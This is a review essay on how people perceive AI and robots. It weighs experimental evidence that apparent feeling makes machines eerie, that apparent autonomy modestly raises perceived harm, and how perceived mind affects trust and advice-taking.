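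Participants felt significantly more eeriness when they believed that the characters were autonomous AIs. They rated those characters as no more or less human-looking or attractive, so appearance can't explain the difference. Their beliefs about the source of the empathy seem to have mattered. A scripted character's kind words come from its writer, but kind words that a computer produces unprompted may seem to express its own feelings. But the eeriest version combined apparent feeling with autonomy, so participants may have disliked the thought of a computer acting on its own, whether or not it seemed to have feelings.

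In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) report four online experiments about a "new generation of robots". People found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan and control itself, and they found the planning robot eerier than a robot with no mind that served only as a tool. Gray and Wegner had found no reliable difference between their planning computer and the ordinary one, but their study was too small to be strong evidence that none exists. The planning computer scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher, and an experiment with 15 people per group would miss a true difference of that size about four times in five.

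Agency probably causes more unease than Gray and Wegner thought. The distinctiveness account can explain this more easily than their expectation account, because people also consider planning and self-control human. The expectation account could still explain it if people expect very little self-control from robots and are surprised to hear of it. Whichever account is right, feeling still causes more unease than planning.

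When Appel and colleagues said that the robot would work in nursing, its mental capacities had less effect on how eerie people found it. People may expect a nurse to have feelings, or at least see them as useful in that job. If so, the same would not apply to a claims system that seems anxious, because software doesn't need feelings to handle insurance claims. The robot's gender did not change the pattern, and there was some evidence that the effects varied nonlinearly with age.

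In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) calculated from one of the 2020 experiments that people found a feeling robot eerier than a tool by 1.08 standard deviations when the text didn't say where the robot worked. Their own two experiments used larger samples, introducing a robot called Ellix to 391 German speakers and 617 Americans. Half the participants read that Ellix could think and feel, and half read that it simply followed its programming. Participants found the Ellix with a mind eerier by 0.98 standard deviations in the first sample and 0.74 in the second. With differences of this size, a random person who read that Ellix had a mind would report more eeriness than a random person who read the other description about 70 to 76% of the time.

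These effects are large by the usual rule of thumb, but far below 3.7. Even the Ellix with a mind averaged only 3.38 among the Germans and 3.78 among the Americans, below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Because that version had both agency and experience, the study can't show how much of the effect came from experience. Grundke and colleagues also excluded 83 people who could not say afterwards which kind of robot they had read about. That makes sense for testing what a belief does, but it probably overstates how much a product description would affect a busy handler who skims it.

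The effect varied considerably between people. In the German sample, a mind raised Ellix's eeriness by 2.00 points among people who enjoyed complex technology less than average (by one standard deviation), but by only 0.97 among those who enjoyed it more than average by the same margin. The American figures were 1.67 and 1.00. The increase was larger among people with more negative attitudes towards robots, rising from 1.07 points to 1.96 in the German sample. Many operators presumably like technology more than most people do. If they resemble the more enthusiastic participants, a mind would add about a quarter to a third less eeriness for them than for someone of average enthusiasm. This extrapolates from people reading about a robot at home, but it suggests that selecting technically minded operators would reduce the problem without removing it.

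### Surprise or a threat to human uniqueness

Grundke and colleagues also used religion to test the distinctiveness account. They expected people with strong monotheistic beliefs to react especially badly to a robot with a mind, because their faith gives humans a special place in creation. Religiosity did not widen the gap between reactions to the two versions of Ellix in either experiment. More religious Germans found the robot somewhat eerier whether or not it had a mind, but more religious Americans did not.

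Religion is only a rough guide to how much someone cares about human uniqueness, because plenty of atheists care about it too. In the second study of the thesis, Ratajczyk measured belief in human uniqueness directly. Ninety-four participants met four characters in a virtual café, ranging from plainly robotic to plainly human. Participants found a moderately human-like robot the eeriest, and those who believed more strongly that human nature is unique found it eerier than others did. There was no such link for the other three characters. The study gives the distinctiveness account only modest support, because the link appeared for just one character and Ratajczyk did not manipulate the belief.

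In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke reports two online experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, on robots that could detect either people's thoughts or their emotions. As predicted, participants found thought detection eerier, and their personality made little difference. This may be because people are used to others noticing their emotions, while no human can read another's thoughts.

Neither robot had to feel anything, so perceived experience is not the only mental ability that can make a machine eerie. The result also fits badly with the distinctiveness explanation, because humans never had this ability and so can't lose a special claim to it. It fits better with the idea that machines are eerie when they have an ability nobody expects of them. A simpler explanation, which needs no theory of minds, is that people want to keep their thoughts private and a robot that can read them invades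 that privacy.

Grundke next tested whether empathy could reduce or even reverse people's dislike of robots that seem to have a mind. Earlier research had found that people feel more empathy for a robot, and like it more, after seeing someone harm it. In the first experiment of *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, 559 people read about a robot with or without a mind and then watched a video in which it was or was not physically harmed. Another 396 people took part in a second experiment. Showing the robot in a harmful situation also had a negative residual effect, so making people feel sorry for a robot is not a dependable way to make them like it.

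The outcome there was likeability rather than eeriness, but people can like a robot and still find it strange. Grundke and colleagues later cited their 2023 work as evidence that people sometimes judge a robot's advanced mental abilities favourably. If so, a claims handler might be both touched and unnerved by the anxious system.

### When people can see the machine

Most of these experiments relied on written descriptions. Karl MacDorman, who also wrote the commentary with Stein, has argued that this matters a great deal. In 2024 he published a meta-regression of ten experiments, a method that combines the results of several studies and checks whether the effect is larger in those with a particular feature. According to the summary in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), a machine's appearance often affected how eerie it seemed more than its supposed capacity to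 feel did. When people could see the machine as well as read about it, the description had a negligible effect.

This is a serious problem for Gray and Wegner's theory as an explanation of Mori's valley. Mori was writing about robots, dolls and artificial hands, all of which people can see. If a description of feelings hardly matters once people can see the robot, then feelings probably aren't what makes a human-like robot eerie. This finding also helps explain the very large effect in the supercomputer experiment, where readers had only a paragraph to judge and one version of it contained something bizarre.

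The evidence from these ten experiments is limited because researchers did not decide at random which ones would include a picture or a robot. Those that did may have differed in other ways, such as describing feelings less vividly. According to Jang and colleagues, MacDorman still considers mind perception important for AI without a body and thinks its influence will probably grow as AI advances.

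MacDorman also ran an experiment that changed people's beliefs about whether machines can be sentient. People who attributed more sentience to robots did not find them eerier, which is evidence against any simple version of the claim that machines are eerier the more they seem to feel.

It is less clear evidence against the four-step explanation, which says that feeling in a machine disturbs people because they don't expect it. Someone who has just come to believe that machines can be sentient should attribute more feeling to a robot but also be less surprised by it, and the effects of these two changes on unease could cancel out. To separate them, an experiment would have to make one robot seem to feel without changing people's general beliefs about machines.

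Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021) did something closer to that and got a different result. People found human-like robots less uncanny when the researchers "dehumanized" them by removing the impression that they could feel. Jang and colleagues report that the drop in perceived feeling accounted for the change. So the evidence is mixed even for machines that people can see.

Other research supports explanations based on appearance. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared the predictions of nine kinds of theory with 136 people's ratings of ten kinds of image. Configural processing explained the ratings best. On this account, people perceive a face or body as a whole and notice when its parts don't fit together. Gray and Wegner concede that monkeys also seem to show an uncanny valley, which suggests that the effect doesn't always depend on seeing a mind.

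### An experiment that varied both looks and mind

Ratajczyk and three colleagues compared the effects of appearance and perceived mind in the third study of the thesis, *Matter Over Mind*. They had 116 people sit in a virtual café and play "20 questions", a guessing game about animals, with a character that looked like either a robot or a human. Some participants believed the character was an AI, and others believed it was another participant in a different room. In fact, a hidden experimenter played recorded lines in every case.

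Ratajczyk and colleagues gave participants an article saying that modern systems show "a surprising level of empathy", to make the AI seem capable of feeling. The character also said things such as "I'm glad I managed". Participants found the robot eerier than the human-looking character. Whether they thought they were playing with an AI or a person made no significant difference to eeriness and did not change the effect of appearance.

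The experiment is limited evidence against Stein and Ohler's finding, although Ratajczyk and colleagues partly copied their deception. Stein and Ohler's participants watched an emotional conversation, while Ratajczyk's played a word-guessing game, and an AI's gladness about a game is a weak sign of an inner life. The experiment also compared an empathic AI with a human rather than with an AI that showed no feelings, so it can't show whether apparent feeling makes an AI eerier.

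The effect of appearance was also small. It explained about 3% of the variation in eeriness, and its *p*-value of 0.049 was just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If a few answers had been different, both results could have been significant or both non-significant. "Appearance matters more than mind" is a reasonable summary of this experiment's ratings, but the evidence for it is weak.

Neither appearance nor the supposed mind affected liking on its own, but the combination did. People tended to prefer a robot body with an AI behind it, or a human body with a person behind it, over the mismatched pairs. They also thought the matching characters behaved more realistically. This fits the idea that people react to broken expectations. It also suggests that it may be hard to say whether looks or minds matter more, because people judge one in light of the other.

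Participants' physical responses did not match their ratings. Their hearts beat faster when they believed another person was present, and their skin showed the strongest electrical response, a sign of arousal, to the human-looking character that supposedly had a person behind it. If eeriness were a form of alarm, the eerier robot should have produced the stronger response. Perhaps people were more excited or self-conscious about playing against a real person.

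### Text-only systems and robots people meet

The case for an uncanny valley of mind is strongest for machines that nobody can see, and many operators work with such machines. The insurance company's systems have no face, and the handler knows them only through a vendor's description and the text on a screen. MacDorman's objection is weakest here. Research on Ellix and on Appel and colleagues' robots suggests that calling one of these systems anxious could make it noticeably eerier to the average reader than a plain tool, though seldom extremely eerie.

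Reading a description of a machine's feelings is different from hearing the machine talk about them itself. Gray and Wegner guessed in 2012 that "a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions" might be unnerving, and Jang and colleagues tested something close to this. They had 193 Korean students hold a scripted text conversation with an AI counsellor called Cure, whose picture showed either a faceless robotic device or a human woman. In the first version, Cure gave only facts about problems such as academic stress. In the second, it recounted a painful experience that someone else had told it about. In the third, it presented the same experience as its own and described how much it had hurt.

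With the robotic picture, students felt closest to Cure when it told someone else's story. They rated intimacy at 3.25 with no story, 4.21 with someone else's story, and 3.45 when Cure described the pain as its own. With the human picture, the ratings were 2.90, 3.35 and 4.11, so students felt closest when Cure described the pain as its own. They did not consider this personal confession more inappropriate than the other versions, so inappropriateness can't easily explain why it lowered intimacy with the robotic picture. Jang and colleagues argue that a strong claim to feeling clashes with what people expect of something that looks like a machine, which is the conflict in Gray and Wegner's third step.

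The experiment did not measure eeriness, however, and people can feel less close to a counsellor without finding it creepy. The peak for the robotic picture also depends on the group that heard someone else's story, and Jang and colleagues removed 21 participants from that group because a burst of suspicious responses had arrived at once. Every student saw a picture, so the results don't show how people respond to text alone. They might recoil from the confessions if they imagine a machine, but welcome them if they imagine a person.

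Jang and colleagues review earlier studies with broadly similar results. In experiments with chatbots and smart speakers, people again found the machines' supposed feelings unnerving. In another study, a chatbot's deep confessions did not create intimacy, and its human-like emotion unsettled some users. There is also evidence that a human-like avatar makes people less comfortable with a chatbot. A company that wants its operators to be comfortable with a text-based system would do well to avoid human-like avatars and expressions of emotion.

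For robots that people meet in person, looks and behaviour seem a better place to start. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) had people interact three times with either Geminoid HI-2, an android built to look like a real man, or the more mechanical Robovie R2. People rated the android eerier than Robovie (3.31 against 3.01), and robots that behaved negatively eerier than those that behaved positively (3.30 against 3.03). Behaviour therefore affected eeriness almost as much as appearance did.

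Familiarity reduced the unease only slightly, if at all. Average eeriness fell from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Three meetings are few compared with months of daily work, and none of the experiments on described feelings followed people long enough to show whether the unease wears off.

Eeriness can affect what people do as well as what they say. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, people broke off encounters more often when a robot had odd features or was hard to tell from a human, and more often said they did so because they felt unnerved. Unlike those participants, an operator who has to watch an unnerving robot all day usually isn't free to leave, but could look at it less often than the job requires.

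## Fear of machines that act on their own

Fear that a machine will cause harm is different from finding it creepy, so it needs its own explanation. A reception robot with glassy eyes can unnerve an operator who doesn't expect it to hurt anyone, and a driverless lorry can seem dangerous without being creepy. The obvious candidate is autonomy, since people may care less about what a machine feels than about what it could do if nobody can stop it.

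Pauketat and colleagues report that 48% of US adults in the 2023 AIMS survey agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction. A survey like this can't show whether people fear AI because it acts on its own, but experiments can.

### Realistic and symbolic threat

Psychologists who study prejudice between human groups distinguish realistic threats from symbolic ones, and researchers now apply the distinction to machines. Realistic threats are threats to tangible things, such as people's jobs, safety or resources. Symbolic threats, which some papers call identity threats, are threats to people's values or to the belief that humans are unique. Claims software poses a realistic threat to a claims handler if it could put them out of work, and a symbolic threat if it makes them think that judging a claimant's honesty no longer takes a human.

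In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten propose that symbolic threat comes from machines' similarity to humans. If so, a machine can threaten people even if it can't do anything to them, as in Stein and Ohler's explanation of why machine minds seem eerie.

People who come to see robots as possibly conscious may feel a greater threat to human distinctiveness without finding robots more dangerous or being put off by them. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment in which videos made some participants more inclined to believe that robots could have a conscious mind. Those participants saw a greater threat to human distinctiveness than the others did (5.06 against 4.08), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much threat they saw to safety (4.21 against 4.33) or jobs (6.09 against 6.35). The participants who were more inclined to believe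 in robot minds also expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues found that very human-like robots can seem to threaten jobs, safety and resources as well as human uniqueness, especially if they also outperform people. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including judges, doctors and care workers, and found that people's fears varied with the psychological traits they thought a job required and with how far they thought AI could have those traits. The results of an experiment on one kind of machine may therefore not apply well to another.

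### Robots that can disobey

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. According to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), the 176 participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

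People who saw the autonomous robots thought that robots in general posed a greater realistic and symbolic threat, had more negative attitudes towards robots, and were more opposed to robotics research. The observed differences can't have been tiny, because if half the participants saw each version, a simple comparison of averages would be statistically significant only if the groups differed by about 0.3 standard deviations or more. However, small studies that reach significance often overestimate the true effect.

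Both kinds of threat helped explain the negative attitudes and the opposition to research, and realistic threat was often the stronger. Worries about jobs, safety and resources therefore seem to matter at least as much as worries about human uniqueness. It is uncertain whether the threats caused the attitudes, though, because Złotowski and colleagues measured both after the same video. People who disliked the robots may have reported more threat to justify their dislike.

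It is also unclear whether the participants feared autonomy or disobedience. A warehouse robot might plan its own route and choose its own tasks but always halt when someone tells it to. It would be fairly autonomous, but it would lack the ability to disobey, which probably alarmed people most. This difference matters to operators because the EU's rules require that they be able to stop a high-risk system. A claims system that picks its own cases but always stops when told to might worry a claims handler much less than the robots in the study worried the participants.

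*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) provides some evidence that control matters. In a laboratory, 125 people interacted with a virtual-reality character they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Situational control and attitudes about human uniqueness both predicted how threatened people felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. These are correlations, so they don't show that giving people more control would make them less afraid.

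### Four versions of Corion

Złotowski and colleagues varied only autonomy, so their experiment can't show whether machines that seemed able to feel would have frightened people as much. Pauketat and colleagues compared autonomy and feeling in the experiments on Corion, the fictional assistant, with 2,702 US adults.

Three pilot studies with another 374 people came first. In the first, 124 participants defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 participants ranked the capacities that belong to each. Their idea of autonomy was fairly coherent, but their idea of sentience mixed emotions with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and life. Free will appeared under both. The third pilot tested the descriptions on 150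 people.

The first experiment varied Corion's autonomy. One group read that it could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and the other that it could not. The second varied its sentience. One group read that Corion "felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze lowered the temperature", and the other that it "did not feel anything". The third and fourth experiments combined these descriptions, presenting Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

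The fourth experiment was about twice as large as the third, and its text no longer used the labels "autonomy" and "sentience." Pauketat and colleagues recruited 1,530 people, excluded 66 who failed an attention check, and lost the data of 13 to a technical error, leaving 1,451.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, converted from the published test statistics for experiments 3 and 4. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

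| Experiment | Participants | Trait varied | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans | Moral treatment of AI | Fairness towards AI | Corion's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | 0.28 | – | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | 0.32 | 0.30 | – | 0.26 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | 0.24 | – | 0.22 | – | 0.82 |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | – | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 2.49 |
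| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | 0.11 | – | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | – | – | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.97 |

### Autonomy raised fear slightly

Autonomy raised perceived harm every time Pauketat and colleagues varied it, but the effect was small and shrank across experiments. In the fourth experiment, autonomy explained about 0.3% of the variation in harm ratings after allowing for the other trait (partial eta squared = 0.003), and the effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.043). Weighted by sample size, the three effects average about 0.16 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, if one person who read about an autonomous Corion and one who didn't were picked at random, the first would see more harm in AI about 55% of the time.

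The harm questions were about robots and AI in general, and one paragraph about a fictional office assistant was unlikely to change people's views of a whole technology much. A question about whether Corion might do harm could have shown a larger effect. This matters for operators because they have to judge a particular system.

Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, where its effect was slightly larger than that of autonomy in the first. The difference between the two traits is less clear than the dashes in the table suggest. In the fourth experiment, the effect of sentience was about 0.06 in one direction or the other. If it was an increase, its difference from the 0.11 for autonomy could easily be chance. The third experiment is better evidence of a difference, because autonomy had an effect of 0.24 there and sentience had almost none. People who read that Corion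 was both autonomous and sentient also saw more harm than people who read that it was only sentient.

### Support for bans on advanced AI

Pauketat and colleagues also asked whether people would support bans on advanced AI, such as a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Autonomy made no significant difference in any of the three experiments that tested it. Sentience raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no effect in the fourth.

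Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the results reversed between the second and third experiments either because ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and changed the news about AI, or because the third experiment explicitly labelled autonomy and sentience as separate, which may have clashed with what readers already believed about sentience. If the labels caused the reversal, removing them in the fourth experiment should have restored the increase, but it didn't. News coverage could explain the first change, but it would need to have shifted again to explain the second.

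Chance is a simpler explanation for the increase and the decrease. Their *p*-values were 0.016 and 0.037, and each experiment tested several outcomes, so one or two false positives would not be surprising. The average of the three effects, weighted by sample size, is almost exactly zero. A description of one sentient assistant probably has little effect on people's support for bans.

Autonomy increased opposition to robotics research in Złotowski and colleagues' experiment but did not increase support for bans here, a difference that is harder to explain. The robots in the video could ignore human commands, which is more alarming than Corion, an assistant that stops doing calculations to read about the wind. Bans on AI-enhanced humans also have little to do with what Corion did.

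### More sympathy than fear

The same descriptions affected moral consideration. Pauketat and colleagues asked one set of questions about how people should treat AI, including whether it deserves respect, and another about whether considerations of fairness apply to it. Autonomy and sentience each raised both scores in most of the experiments. The effects of sentience on moral treatment in the second experiment (*p* = 0.054) and of autonomy on fairness in the third (*p* = 0.060) fell just short of significance.

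In the fourth experiment, participants gave Corion the least moral consideration when it had neither trait, and they gave it no more when it had both than when it had one. Ordinary readers may therefore think a machine deserves some consideration if it has either feelings or a goal of its own.

Autonomy increased moral consideration at least as much as it increased fear in most of these comparisons. In the first experiment, its effects on the two moral scores were 0.44 and 0.33, compared with 0.28 for perceived harm. In the fourth, they were 0.24 and 0.18, compared with 0.11. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) cites two earlier studies that also linked autonomy to moral consideration. In one, by Lima and colleagues, people were more willing to grant rights to AI systems and robots described as "fully autonomous". In the other, by Chernyak and Gary, children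 gave more moral consideration to a robot that seemed to move by itself than to one under human control.

The story that participants read after the description may have encouraged sympathy for Corion. In it, Corion's boss said Corion was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues could stop. Readers might think this unfair to an assistant that would rather be reading, whereas overtime is no hardship for a calculator. Because every participant read the story, it can't explain the differences between groups by itself, but it may have made Corion's goals and feelings matter more to readers.

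*Robocalypse?* proposes that greater autonomy makes people evaluate robots both more positively and more negatively. An autonomous robot can seem intelligent and reduce people's workload while also seeming to threaten their safety and identity. An operator who feels both ways might act on either feeling, depending on what the system has just done.

### Why the average effect of sentience is larger

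Pauketat and colleagues also combined the results of their four experiments and found that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70). These averages cover 42 effects on seven outcomes, and only six of the 42 are effects on perceived harm, so they don't show that people fear a sentient machine more than an autonomous one.

Most of the gap comes from ratings of Corion's mind. In the fourth experiment, sentience raised these ratings by 1.97 standard deviations and autonomy by 0.71. Part of the sentience effect is close to a check that participants read the description, because they rated whether Corion is capable of "having feelings" and those given the sentient description were told that it is. Pauketat and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the analysis without the separate ratings of autonomy and sentience, but they kept the mind scale.

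The moral ratings contributed less, and less consistently. Sentience had the larger effect on them in the third and fourth experiments, but autonomy's effects in the first experiment were larger than those of sentience in the second. Autonomy had the larger average effect on perceived harm, which is the opposite of the order in the overall averages. Even if both non-significant effects of sentience were increases, its average effect on perceived harm would be about 0.08, or half that of autonomy.

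### Inferring autonomy from sentience

If feeling doesn't frighten people, the second experiment needs explaining, because a sentient Corion made AI seem more harmful there. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers inferred autonomy from sentience and feared the autonomy. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reader learns that Corion has moods, pleasures and irritations.
2. The reader assumes that something with feelings also has wants, and can act on them.
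3. A machine that acts on its own wants might act against people's interests.
4. The reader therefore rates AI as more harmful, although the text never said that Corion could act independently.

The pilot studies support the second step, since participants listed free will as part of sentience. The second experiment also supports it, since the sentient description raised perceived autonomy by about 37 points out of 100 (*d* = 1.64). Participants also inferred sentience from autonomy, but less strongly. In the first experiment, the autonomous description raised perceived sentience by about 30 points.

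The account also predicts that sentience will stop raising fear once readers know how autonomous Corion is, because they have less to infer. In the third and fourth experiments, everyone read either that Corion could act on its own or that it couldn't. In these experiments, sentience raised perceived autonomy by only about 0.4 standard deviations and no longer affected perceived harm. This is the best evidence for the account, although the news about AI, among other things, had also changed by then.

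Inferred autonomy could explain roughly half of the effect in the second experiment. In the first, perceived harm rose by 0.48 points on a scale from 1 to 7 as perceived autonomy rose by 63 points. If harm rises in proportion, 37 points of inferred autonomy should add about 0.28. Perceived harm actually rose by about 0.53, so some of the fear may have come from the machine's apparent ability to feel or from another part of the description, such as the sentient Corion's "unlimited sensing capacities", which could sound like surveillance. But the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.12 to 0.93, so inferred autonomy could also explain all of it.

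Pauketat and colleagues examined the account directly with path analyses of the fourth experiment. A path analysis estimates how much of an effect is consistent with a particular chain, here from the description to perceived autonomy and then to perceived harm. They found preliminary support for this chain, but not for one leading to support for bans.

The ratings fit the proposed order of events, but these analyses can't show that the events happened in that order, because only the description was randomly assigned. Someone who already fears AI may also be quick to see a will of its own in Corion, which would link the two ratings even if neither caused the other. The analyses were also exploratory, meaning that Pauketat and colleagues had not committed to this test in advance. A stronger test would be to repeat the second experiment and tell a random half of the readers that Corion can never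 act without an instruction.

Another possible explanation is a halo effect. *Parental Acceptance of Children's Storytelling Robots* suggests that perceived experience and perceived agency reinforce each other, so a machine that seems impressive in one way comes to seem impressive in the other. This would explain why each description of Corion raised both ratings, but it doesn't explain as well why the inference from feeling to autonomy is stronger than the reverse. That difference may arise because some people find it hard to imagine a machine that feels but has no will. Pauketat and colleagues concede that this combination is the hardest of the four to picture, and their example is organoid intelligence, which few readers will have heard of.

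### Unease at feeling, fear of autonomy

In experiments by Gray and Wegner and by Appel and colleagues, people were more unsettled by machines that could feel than by machines that could plan. In the Corion experiments, autonomy raised perceived harm more reliably than sentience did. These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different reactions to different traits.

Gray and Wegner asked how creepy a particular computer was, whereas Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI in general may harm people. A machine that feels can break people's expectations without giving them a reason to expect harm, but a machine with its own goals gives them that reason even if it seems ordinary in other ways.

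Planning is also a much milder ability than autonomy. The planning supercomputer had self-control and thought ahead, but nothing suggested that it would set its own goals. It could have been planning deliveries for someone else. People felt little unease about it, but this is very weak evidence of how they would respond to a computer that abandoned those deliveries to pursue a goal of its own.

Pauketat and colleagues offer a further explanation based on human uniqueness. Earlier research found that people feel more threatened when nonhumans have capacities that seem uniquely human, such as autonomy, than when they have capacities that animals share, such as pain. On this view, a computer that feels pain doesn't threaten human uniqueness, because animals such as chickens feel pain too. The Corion experiments don't test this idea well, because the harm questions don't separate symbolic threats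 from realistic ones. *Anti Robot Speciesism* provides some evidence against it, since belief in robot consciousness increased the threat to human distinctiveness, but people's idea of consciousness includes much more than pain.

Unease at machines that feel and fear of machines that act on their own partly overlap. Złotowski and colleagues used an attitude questionnaire with items about feeling "uneasy" or "nervous" with robots, and those feelings also increased when the robots were autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kitchens and Meier in which people found an AI with both cognitive and emotional abilities scarier than an AI with only one of them. Researchers could measure the overlap by asking the same people how eerie and how dangerous each of the four Corions seems.

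For the insurance company, this suggests that calling a claims system "anxious" will probably make it seem odder but not much more dangerous, unless the handler assumes that it might act on its anxiety, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. Telling the handler that the system can't act outside its assigned claims might prevent that assumption. The other system "plans several steps ahead", but planning isn't autonomy, so this should cause little fear as long as the handler believes that the company chooses the goals.

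### Fear among people who know the technology

Operators may be more or less afraid of autonomy than the people in these online samples. Mays (2024), in *Authentic impediments*, found that people's beliefs about robots predicted robophobia, or fear of robots, better than the robots' traits, which had no significant effect. The strongest predictors included beliefs about whether robots have agency and whether they threaten human identity. If the same is true at work, an operator's existing beliefs about AI could affect their fear more than the system's traits do.

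Mays also found more robophobia among people who felt less competent with technology, so most operators should be less fearful than average. But people with a stronger internal locus of control, the belief that their own actions determine what happens to them, were also more fearful. A company might well look for that trait in people who supervise machines.

Heavy use of AI doesn't seem to protect people from this fear either. In the preprint *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, learning about platforms where AI agents talk to one another without direct human involvement made people more likely to see AI as an existential threat. The effect was especially strong among heavy users of AI, who may understand better than others what such agents can do, or may find the idea easier to picture.

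## Trust, reliance on advice and reactions to errors

An operator might well rely less on a machine that seems creepy or threatening. But many studies have found that people trust machines more when the machines seem human, which includes seeming to have a mind. Both could be true if perceived agency and perceived experience affect trust differently.

### A self-driving car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned each to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car that the participant drove. The second controlled its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. The third drove itself in the same way, but it was named Iris, and a recorded human voice explained its features instead of the experimenter.

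After about six minutes, participants rated the car's mind and how much they trusted it. They then drove a second course, where another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a practically unavoidable crash. Waytz and colleagues measured how much each participant's heart rate rose and had students rate from video how startled each one looked. The researchers took calmness as a sign of trust.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
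|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Stated trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The scores for trust, calmness and blame are standardised, so 0 is roughly the average for all participants. Waytz and colleagues combined stated trust and calmness into one score, which was about half a standard deviation higher for Iris than for the nameless self-driving car. People were clearly calmer with Iris, but the difference in stated trust was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). Time spent looking away from the simulator is probably the closest of these measures to reliance. It was no higher with Iris, but people looked away so little in either car that a difference would have been hard to detect. A friendly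 voice may calm people in a crash without convincing them that the car drives well.

The experiment can't show which part of perceived mind mattered, because it averaged four ratings into one score. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route, anticipate events and "feel what was happening around it". These ratings cover competence, agency and sensing, but not pain or emotion. Someone who gave Iris a high score may just have thought it had good sensors.

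Later research also fails to separate perceived intelligence from perceived experience. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies linking human-likeness to trust in shopping chatbots, robots that do arithmetic and software that classifies images. To avoid this problem, they measured the two perceptions separately in their own experiment.

### Perceived minds and advice-taking

Each participant in the population quiz answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, with advice supposedly from ChatGPT. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on scales from 1 to 100. Ratings of ten states, including memory, reasoning and planning, made up an intelligence score, and ratings of the other ten, including fear, guilt and happiness, made up an experience score. About half the participants rated ChatGPT before the quiz and the rest did so afterwards.

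Participants disagreed with the advice on 39% of questions and switched to the supposed ChatGPT answer in 58% of those cases. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often. Those who rated its experience higher switched less often, after controlling for perceived intelligence.

The published coefficient of −1.04 means that each extra point of perceived experience went with a drop of about one percentage point in advice-taking, but only at one level of perceived intelligence. This is because the statistical model includes an interaction term, which allows the effect of one rating to depend on the other. That level is zero unless the researchers first centred the ratings by subtracting the average from each. Nobody could rate ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, because the scale began at 1.

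Colombatto and colleagues don't state whether they centred the ratings, but the standard errors suggest that they didn't. The standard error is 0.51 for experience and only 0.08 for intelligence, a gap typical of models that estimate an effect far from where most of the data lie. If the ratings were uncentred, the effect of experience at the average intelligence rating of 59.39 is about −1.04 + (0.01 × 59.39), or −0.45. Because the 0.01 is rounded, the effect could be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.74, even before allowing for sampling error. At −0.45, ten more points of perceived experience would go with roughly 4 or 5 percentage points less advice-taking.

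The coefficient for intelligence, 0.31, is less of a problem because, if the ratings were uncentred, it applies to people who attributed no experience to ChatGPT, and most participants attributed very little. For people who attributed none, a rise of one standard deviation (25 points) in perceived intelligence would go with about 8 percentage points more advice-taking.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see knowledge and memory as relevant to getting facts right, but see a machine with emotions as volatile or biased. That would explain the pattern, but the experiment didn't test it. Their intelligence score also combines competence with agency, so people may have taken advice because they thought ChatGPT knew a lot about countries, and cared little whether it could plan or decide.

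### Stated trust and actual reliance

Participants also rated how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About 43% chose the lowest answer, a larger share than in Colombatto and Fleming's earlier survey. Participants who gave higher ratings tended to report more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general (*r* = 0.25), but only slightly more trust in its advice on the quiz (*r* = 0.11). They also tended to follow its advice slightly less (*r* = −0.10).

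The correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking is so weak that there may be none. But the experiment gives good evidence against the common worry that people who think an AI is conscious will follow its advice more readily. Colombatto and colleagues calculated that the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. They suggest that consciousness ratings combine perceived intelligence, which is associated with more advice-taking, and perceived experience, which is associated with less, so the two roughly cancel out.

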